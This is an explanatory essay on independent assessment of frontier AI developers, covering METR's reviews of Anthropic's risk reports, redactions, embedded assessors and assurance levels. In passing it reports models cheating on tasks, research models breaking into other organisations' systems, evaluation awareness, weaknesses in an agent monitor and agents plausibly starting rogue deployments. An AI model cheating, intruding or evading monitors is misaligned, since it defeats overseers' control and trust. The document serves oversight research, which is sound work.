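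METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's missing answer to a survey question as a negative answer. Correcting a single answer probably wouldn't have changed anybody's view of the risk, especially since METR already considered the survey weak. But the error favoured Anthropic's conclusion, and someone who had only the summary couldn't have noticed it.

With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one of those fields.

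This case shows most clearly the difference between agreeing with a conclusion and finding that the evidence supports it. A "pass" from METR would have been accurate about Opus 4.6 but would have misled readers about Anthropic's methods. Those methods matter for the next model, because nobody will have months of public experience with it when Anthropic decides whether to use it. If Anthropic's evidence couldn't have ruled out the danger this time, readers should be cautious about the same kind of evidence next time, even though the conclusion was reasonable.

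As in March, METR reviewed both the original text and Anthropic's planned changes, and advised readers to start with the review of the original. The changes didn't fix the main problem. In the updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR also objected that Anthropic had concentrated on models that could fully automate research. It pointed out that AI might substantially speed up AI research well before then, and that this could be dangerous too. This objection became more important later in the year.

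### October 2026: low risk, but doubtful methods

In August 2026 Anthropic published a much longer report. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it was 186 pages long, and Anthropic had raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Readers could learn from the developer itself that the risk had increased, but they couldn't tell from these labels by how much.

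Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

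That last doubt should greatly reduce the weight a reader gives to Anthropic's reassuring results. A reassuring result is weak evidence if it would probably have appeared even at a higher risk, just as a clean report is weak evidence when the assessor passes most defective systems. Most of the reader's confidence has to come from something else, and the reviewers drew most of theirs from the models' limited abilities.

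Reassurance based on a model's limited ability weakens as the model improves, whereas better safeguards can protect people from more capable models. Readers who knew why METR agreed the risk was low would therefore want a new assessment as soon as Anthropic had a much stronger model, while readers who knew only that it agreed might expect the same answer the following year.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report. After reading them, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out themselves, but they can now lower their estimate of the monitoring without seeing the examples.

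Some of METR's doubts were less new. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) already acknowledged, in its list of limitations, that evaluation awareness might be more common and models' covert abilities stronger than the company believed. METR had raised the first problem in both of its earlier reviews of sabotage risk. Those comments may have influenced Anthropic, or the company may have reached the same view independently. Either way, readers gain less from an assessor's objection once the developer has accepted it in print.

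The reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the broader access that METR later received. This makes their agreement weaker evidence than it might seem, because they had fewer chances to find something Anthropic had missed. The limited access weakens their criticisms less, since reviewers can spot weak reasoning from the report alone.

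### November 2026: "not yet" twice as fast

By August, AI's effect on the speed of research had become a central question in Anthropic's own report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

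An acceleration factor is a ratio:

> acceleration = rate of progress now ÷ rate of progress before

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. At that acceleration, a model's test score that used to rise by 10 points a year would now rise by 19.7.

Brinsa also compares the wording. The public version described research as faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

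The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate. But a reader could reasonably have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and would have had no reason to think Anthropic believed the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". EY's statement that EVRAZ's assumptions "fell within an acceptable range" had the same weakness.

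Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, put the likely rate at about twice the earlier one, but Brinsa notes that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised the team. The 1.97 figure also comes from a single indicator, and outsiders can't check it without the private report.

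The number 2 mattered because Anthropic had used it in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI's contribution must be a plausible cause of the increase, rather than something else such as more computing power.

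A company meets the first condition if it expects its acceleration to reach 2. If it estimates its acceleration at just under 2 and its models keep improving, it has good reason to expect 2 soon. Answering "not yet" therefore doesn't fully settle whether it has crossed the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible, since an early warning is only useful if it comes before the danger. The first supports Anthropic's conclusion, but the second suggests to readers that the company may have been late to acknowledge a warning under its own policy.

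Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in its assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted text, went further and argued that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In early November, the company had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November 2026, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. The timing doesn't prove that METR prompted the change, but it suggests that METR's disagreement in November was substantive and that the August report had reassured readers too much.

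### Repeated wording and repeated findings

METR's reviews repeat a lot of text. The definitions of analytical rigour, adequacy of information and agreement, and the four criteria for judging redactions, are word for word the same in the October 2025 review and the review of the February 2026 version. METR (2026) also reused passages in the review of the 3 March version, where the changes were mostly deletions.

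This repetition is useful because it lets readers compare the grades for Opus 4 with those for Opus 4.6, just as the standard opening sentences of SOC 2 reports make those reports easier to compare. Most of the findings are specific to one review and could not be reused in another by changing the names. A sentence about the 16-person survey would be false in the review of the pilot, and the pilot's story about the corrected answer on training would make no sense in the March review.

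Similarity software could easily miss the most important repetition. METR's summary of the pilot and its summary for Opus 4.6 each include a sentence agreeing with Anthropic, and the two sentences give readers nearly the same verdict in different words. Only 3 of the 24 four-word phrases in the later sentence (about 13%) also appear in the earlier one, and all 3 come from the shared opening, "Overall, we agree with Anthropic that".

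The verdicts are also vague. In the pilot review, METR called the risk "low" in the summary and "very low" later, and gave no probability for either. One reader could take "very low" to mean one in a thousand and another could take it to mean one in a million, and both would think METR agreed with them. When Anthropic moved its rating to "low" in August, neither would have known how much to change their estimate.

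METR repeated its 2025 objection about evaluation awareness in 2026 because it thought Anthropic still hadn't dealt with the problem adequately. Knowing the earlier report also helped METR notice an omission. In the pilot, Anthropic's conclusion had depended partly on no other major AI developer using a Claude model on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The first version of the Opus 4.6 report left out this condition, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. Someone who read only the new report would have been unlikely to notice that the condition was missing.

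### One assessor and one developer

Five rounds of reviews involving one reviewer and one developer can't show how well this kind of assurance works in general. The reviews cover different models and dangers, and METR had much more information for some reviews than for others. The growing criticism could mean that Anthropic's arguments got worse, that more capable models made the same arguments less convincing, or that METR learned where to look for problems. Rousseau and Zehms could separate an audit partner's style from the client because they had data on partners with several clients. Because this series covers only Anthropic, readers can't tell how much of the criticism reflects METR's style and how much reflects Anthropic's risk.

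Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. The rules for financial auditors would probably treat some ties like these as conflicts of interest.

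Money may be less of a conflict of interest here than in an ordinary audit. For instance, METR (2026) tested another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement. But an assessor can still want to keep a developer's goodwill, for example to get early access to models that few outsiders can study. Anthropic also had the right to stop METR from publishing several of these reviews.

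METR doesn't seem to simply approve whatever Anthropic writes, since it has called the company's evidence inadequate and suggested that Anthropic had crossed one of its own thresholds. But METR has never rejected the main conclusion of one of these reports. The risk may really have been low every time, or METR may need an unusually strong reason to contradict Anthropic on the point that matters most. Readers can't tell which explanation is right until METR either rejects a main conclusion or accepts one that later proves wrong.

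## How access, redaction and publication rights shape a report

METR could review only the evidence Anthropic showed it, and it needed Anthropic's permission to publish anything confidential. Other assessors who work inside AI developers accept similar conditions. Two assessors could find the same weakness but publish very different reports if only one had the right to describe it.

### Where evidence can drop out

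A developer can keep evidence from readers by refusing to show the assessor a document or a model, or by redacting evidence from the public report. It can also block the report, or delay it until the findings are out of date. Readers are worst off if the developer's agreement with the assessor forbids mentioning these restrictions, because readers will then think the report is complete.

METR (2026) accepted several of these limits when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on the results. METR had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

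The post was still informative, and OpenAI's approval rights evidently didn't keep out all unfavorable findings. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR had also caught this model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software.

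Anthropic held a veto over Jurkovic and colleagues' October review of its risk report. It redacted nothing, and METR published some severe criticism. But even an unused veto makes a bland report harder to interpret, because the assessor may have found no problems or may have left a criticism out of the draft to avoid an argument.

### Embedded assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since agreed to let assessors work on their premises. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto what they publish, a point Boero (2026) makes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants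 s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, the assessors see the material and give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic's other assessors, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

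Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised "employee level" access in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR; Transluce; Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

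The approach that METR published on 14 October covers what it may tell readers about redactions. METR's agreements with developers have varied on everything else.

| Arrangement | What the assessor sees | What the developer can remove | Veto or delay | What the assessor can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic | The internal version of the risk report | Anthropic removed nothing | Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it | That Anthropic had a veto and removed nothing |
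| Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff, 15 October 2026 | Much of what an employee can see | Narrowly defined sensitive information | No veto | Under METR's approach, whether redactions mattered |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | Material agreed for each assessment | Confidential information | OpenAI can ask for a delay | For Apollo and Transluce, how the limits affected their conclusions |
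| METR's own approach, 14 October 2026 | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement | Whether the developer removed anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |

The details of the OpenAI agreements matter at least as much as these headings. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms, which let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. This rule is sensible but hard to enforce, since an unfavourable finding will often rest on confidential evidence.

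Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from an assessor who repeats gossip or misunderstands a remark, but talking to staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a company. For example, an engineer might mention that a safety test was rushed when no document proves it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the remark, Apollo can tell readers only that OpenAI refused and how this limits its conclusions.

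Transluce will have six weeks from early December to study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce can ask for more access, and if OpenAI refuses, it can publish the request and the refusal. It can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about any such model. This is a serious gap, because the first agreements focus on models during training and internal use. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete findings, so the directors may read about a danger that the public version leaves out.

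METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run so far in which a model learns from rewards (reinforcement learning). METR chooses its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is less like assurance, because its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the four agreements overall but doesn't think they fulfil Altman's promise.

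OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods", a term from software security for the time a company gets to fix a flaw before outsiders publish it. A short delay can be justified. Earlier this year, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Publishing these before OpenAI fixed them could have made the system easier to evade. But the delay also means that readers learn about a past version of the system. OpenAI has said that it patched the weaknesses affecting its live system, but METR has not verified this.

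### METR's assessment of research acceleration

The best test so far of what readers get from deep access is METR's assessment of how much faster Anthropic's research has become, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

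Some of the data concerned models Anthropic had never released. Brinsa adds that METR didn't ask to try these models itself and wasn't given the chance, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR still got more access than it expected.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade, such as making a program pass its tests. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score.

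| Basis of the estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of which models to include. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 could arise because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

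METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest interpretation, if progress went from 1 unit a year to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, and progress without it would have been 1.2 units a year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but far less certain about AI's share. In informal polls, Anthropic staff thought AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Research may not speed up by as much, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of two days may still have to wait a week for the result.

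METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing:

| Evidence METR used | Does the public report include it? |
|---|---|
| Trend in benchmark scores | Yes |
| Researchers' comments and informal staff polls | Yes, in part |
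| Key intermediate measures of progress | No |
| Estimates of algorithmic progress, meaning gains from better methods rather than more compute | No |
| Details of bottlenecks and forecasts | No |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

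Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. A competitor who learned which methods had produced the largest gains could copy them, and this might speed up the whole industry, one of the dangers the assessment addressed. But the same evidence was relevant to whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy, so the company also had an interest in who saw it. An outsider can't tell whether each redaction was as narrow as possible.

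The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers lose little when a trustworthy assessor summarises evidence that clearly points one way, but when experts could reasonably disagree, they lose the chance to hear other interpretations. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 is almost as wide as the range from the public benchmark analyses, so readers can't tell from the numbers how far the hidden evidence changed METR's view, or in which direction.

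Press summaries left out further detail. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". That is a fair short version, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the fact that the real figure could easily be 1.3 times.

METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. This left a gap in the report that redaction did not cause. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. Because METR disclosed this, readers at least won't assume that its eleven weeks inside the company covered the question.

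### What a redaction statement can restore

A redaction statement is an assessor's note on what the developer removed from a report and whether the removed material mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. In its short redaction statement, METR wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

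A METR statement without reservations resembles a financial auditor's unqualified opinion and has some of the same weaknesses. METR even calls a statement with reservations "qualified". METR decided what counted as important, and it acknowledged that this was subjective. Companies had removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, but METR didn't consider them important enough to qualify the statement.

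Standard wording can help readers compare reports, as METR's two reports of 5 November show. Both begin with the same explanation of Anthropic's right to redact and METR's right to disclose it. In its review of the section on automated research, METR wrote only that the report described all the redactions important to its conclusions. In the acceleration assessment, METR added that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence. Someone who reads both can therefore see that the acceleration assessment's conclusion depends more on trusting METR.

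An assessor's right to say publicly that something important was redacted may also discourage unnecessary redactions. A developer gains less by removing an embarrassing result if readers know that something important is missing. The effect is probably weaker if the assessor can't say what the missing material is about, because readers may assume it's harmless. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secrets they protected.

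Readers learn more from a list of removed items than from a general assurance. In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Sato listed what was removed from METR's report on GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and background on an interim report. Readers have to take METR's word that none of this affected its conclusions, but they can see that the list contains no test results.

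An assessor can also comment on redactions in the developer's own report. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, it compared the internal and public versions and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. This is useful to the public, who can't see the internal version to make the comparison themselves.

Readers of a report with no redactions may still not have all the evidence, because a developer can leave evidence out when writing the report. The February 2026 risk report on automated research contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. In its updated review, METR said it had not examined whether leaving out this evidence was appropriate.

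A redaction statement also can't cover a company that isn't in the report. METR let companies leave the exercise behind the *Frontier Risk Report* at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and it would not have told readers if any had left. Suppose ten developers join such an exercise, three have serious weaknesses in how they monitor their AI agents, and two of those three leave. The public report would then show a serious weakness at one of eight developers, or 12.5%, when the share of the original ten was 30%. Readers would get the wrong impression of the industry even if everything in the report, including the redaction statement, were accurate.

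METR was open about this and about its own caution. It wanted good working relationships with the companies, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Leaving out a weak claim is good practice, but avoiding comparisons is a greater loss to readers, because a customer or regulator may most want to know which developer has the worst safeguards.

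However, the four companies had no right to approve that report. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes for accuracy or to add information.

### The dispute over METR's independence

Because so much evidence is hidden, a reader's confidence depends largely on whether METR would report bad news about Anthropic. In September 2026 Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges calls the comparison false. Bank supervisors work for a government and have legal powers, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw.

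Gyges makes three further objections, besides METR's social ties to AI company staff:

- **Size:** METR has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes that few of them test models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
- **Tokens:** METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges argues that these could be worth millions of dollars.
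- **Funding:** METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme financed by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof.

Anthropic requires assessors to be independent and to have expertise in testing the most capable models, including how such tests go wrong. An assessor shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. METR probably meets the expertise requirement as well as anyone, and nobody has alleged that it holds equity in Anthropic.

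Dependence is harder to rule out. METR confirms in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it uses tokens from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens that METR needs to test a developer's model are a cost of the job, and an assessor who had to buy them might run fewer tests. Free tokens for METR's other research are more like a benefit, so Gyges has a point. In the acceleration assessment, METR mostly used Anthropic's tokens to analyse data.

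METR depends even more on access. It acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Its account of the *Frontier Risk Report* shows that the wish for good relations had already influenced what it published. This is stronger evidence for Gyges's case than the funding chain, which requires guessing at a donor's intentions, because METR itself describes the effect.

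METR also disclosed that one member of the acceleration team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. That review helps, but it can't remove the wider problem that developers want to hire the people who can assess the most capable models, and many of those people may hope to work for a developer later.

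Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. That seems right if a check means the power to stop the company or compel it to answer, and two and a half people could examine only a small part of what thousands do. But METR's reports can still inform readers, since METR criticised Anthropic while the company held a veto and reported the redactions at the risk of losing access. A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it would have no veto over the embedded team's reports, which answers part of the objection.

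Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review it publicly for conflicts of interest. The review could show how serious the social and financial ties are, but it would not make METR larger or its access more secure. An assessor would need an enforceable contract or a law to secure its access. Illinois's audit requirement will help, although developers will still be able to replace an auditor whose report they dislike.

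## How an AI assurance report can be made informative

Even with secure access and no risk of a veto, an AI assessor has a harder time deciding what to write than a financial auditor does. This is because developers make few definite claims about the worst AI risks, and there are no agreed rules for checking those claims.

### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. Most of what companies say about loss of control, the danger that AI systems escape human direction, is too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. The methods for assessing this risk are also unsettled. For example, if a model does well on a benchmark for good behaviour, outsiders can't easily tell whether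 training made the model safer or only taught it to pass the test.

Cotra therefore wants assessors to spend less time checking existing claims and more time producing new evidence. They would form hypotheses about the risk, find ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they could. Readers would still have to trust that the assessors weren't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust the assessors' judgment on every hard question, because they could judge the evidence themselves.

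Cotra expects competing developers to benefit too. Sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult for them, so they learn about each other's safety work mainly from published papers and risk reports, which rarely contain enough detail to copy. Scientists outside the companies could take part in debates about standards. Their incentives differ from the companies' because a catastrophe would hurt them but faster progress would earn them comparatively little. Published evidence would also expose weak assessors, because readers who see only a verdict can't tell a tough investigation from a friendly one.

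In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems. Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. METR later investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, and published its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra, who worked on that investigation, thinks a careful reader can now interpret the findings about as well as the investigators can.

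METR has proposed gathering public evidence on whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment, whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught, and how much AI is speeding up research. *Total research transparency would be nice* discusses the far more radical idea of letting everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code, and run the same experiments. That would make rules much easier to write and enforce, but no leading developer is close to agreeing to it.

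The same shortage of evidence is also an argument for confidential access. An assessor who promises secrecy can read material that developers won't publish, and Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between assessors' understanding of its systems and its own. An assessor who insisted on publishing everything might see much less, so readers could have access to all the evidence behind a report but find that evidence weak. Many readers, such as company directors and state officials, also need a conclusion because they can't spend a month on technical appendices before deciding what to do.

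Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, add that transparency alone does not address the risk. They want outside audits based on credible standards, which they don't trust the industry to write. Cotra also wants standards but thinks nobody can write good ones until the evidence is public, so they disagree partly about what has to come first.

Cotra's side seems stronger for now, because experts often disagree about what the evidence on loss of control means. But an assessor can combine approaches in one report by reading confidential documents, reaching a conclusion, and publishing all the evidence except the parts whose release would do real damage.

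Developers face the same choice in their own documents. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends that companies publish, instead of a safety case, a report that compiles the evidence on catastrophic risk and discusses the biggest problems with their current practices. Such a report would give an assessor more information, because a company arguing that its model is safe has little reason to point out weaknesses.

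### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, researchers proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which combine confidential access with a public statement of how thoroughly the assessor investigated. A level describes the assessor's confidence in its conclusion, whether favorable or unfavorable. In principle, an assessor could assign a high level to the conclusion that a company's safeguards are very poor.

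| Level | Access | Work | What a reader may conclude | What the assessor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with several versions of a model, plus some internal documents | Run tests for dangerous abilities, read documents, interview key staff | The assessor found no glaring problem in the system it tested | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
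| 2, moderate | Months, with deeper access to models, samples of training logs, records of decisions and staff from several teams | Repeat some of the developer's tests, attack its safeguards, check that the tested model is the one in use | The company does what it claims in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and the right to examine any system or decision | Monitor continuously and review major decisions as they happen | The conclusion is very likely to be true of the company as a whole | Extremely sophisticated deception |
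| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several independent teams look for active attempts to cheat | The conclusion holds even if the company tries to deceive the assessors | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

The researchers very roughly estimated the cost of level 1 at $300,000 to $600,000 and of level 2 at $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 might cost several million dollars a year. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

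METR's September 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.1 resembles a short level 1 assessment, at the lower end of the range, though METR didn't assign it a level. METR could use the model for ten business days. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and it interviewed one member of Anthropic's staff.

The higher levels cover the whole company because an accurate assessment of one system can still misjudge the danger the company poses. For example, a company might have strong controls on the model it sells but run a more capable model internally with fewer controls. A favourable report on the first model would be accurate, but it would badly mislead readers who took it as a report on the company.

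Under the proposal, a full report contains the scope, including what the assessor left out and why; the level; the conclusions, with any reservations; the reasoning; recommendations; and detailed documentation where the assessor can provide it safely. The company's board and relevant executives get the full report, as do regulators in some cases. The public gets a standard summary of the scope, the level and the conclusions.

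That summary would fit on a certificate, while the parts most likely to change a careful reader's estimate, such as the reasoning and the recommendations, could stay private. A level could then easily become a label that customers ask suppliers for, so they might request "level 2" the way they now request SOC 2 Type 2. A developer could also advertise its level without mentioning an unfavourable conclusion.

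The definitions add to this danger because they mostly describe what goes into an assessment. A higher assurance level is more useful to readers only if assessors working at that level pass fewer defective systems, and nobody has measured whether they do.

Researchers could measure this by planting known flaws and counting how many the assessors find at each level. If assessors found 8 of 20 at level 1 and 15 of 20 at level 2, a reader would know roughly how much the extra months had helped. The planted flaws would have to be realistic, though. Anthropic has tested its own methods on models that it trained to misbehave. When METR reviewed those tests in 2025, it found the successes unsurprising because the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. Catching them was weak evidence that Anthropic would catch rarer or more sophisticated ones.

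### What to include and what it costs

A report needs an exact claim, narrow enough that someone could prove it wrong. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* concluded that AI agents inside the participating companies in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents did not have the means to make such deployments highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. This is much more useful than "risk is low", because readers learn whose agents METR meant, when, and what it thought they could and could not do. However, an exact claim covers less, and a developer may push for one that it knows it can meet.

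Readers also need to know what the assessor excluded. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed at the top of their October review that they had worked only from Anthropic's risk report. Such a statement takes two lines, but choosing what to list is harder, because no assessor tests everything and few people would read a list of 60 exclusions. The report should list those that could change its conclusion, especially any that the developer requested.

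Graded findings let readers see which parts of an argument are weak, as METR's three grades did for the pilot report. The earlier calculation showed that extra grades add little information unless the assessor is willing to use the bad ones. A developer that can't get a "significant" issue removed may try to get it called "minor" instead, so the assessor should define the grades before starting work.

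"We found no failures" is a poor substitute for an estimate. Suppose an assessor tries to get past a safeguard 20 times and fails every time. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to work, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the true success rate for such attempts is below about 14%:

> (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

After 200 failed attempts, the limit falls to 1.5%. The sentence "we found no failures" would be true in both cases, but the difference would matter a great deal to an attacker who can try 1,000 times. Narrowing the range further takes more testing, with another 200 attempts needed to halve the limit to about 0.75%.

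Changes since the last report are easy to misread because several things change at once. In its August risk report, Anthropic listed changes to its safety policy since the previous report, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company can move further from a threshold because its model became safer, the test changed or the company moved the threshold. To separate these causes, an assessor has to apply the old test and the old threshold to the new model, which takes time the developer would probably rather spend on the new test.

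An assessor should also count the issues the developer corrected before publication, as METR did when it reported that the pilot had started with 23. Counting them takes the assessor little effort but could make developers more guarded. They might polish a report for weeks before showing it to anyone, which would lower the count without improving the company's work. For the Mythos 5.1 test, METR disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. Readers would learn more if METR also said which edits affected the findings.

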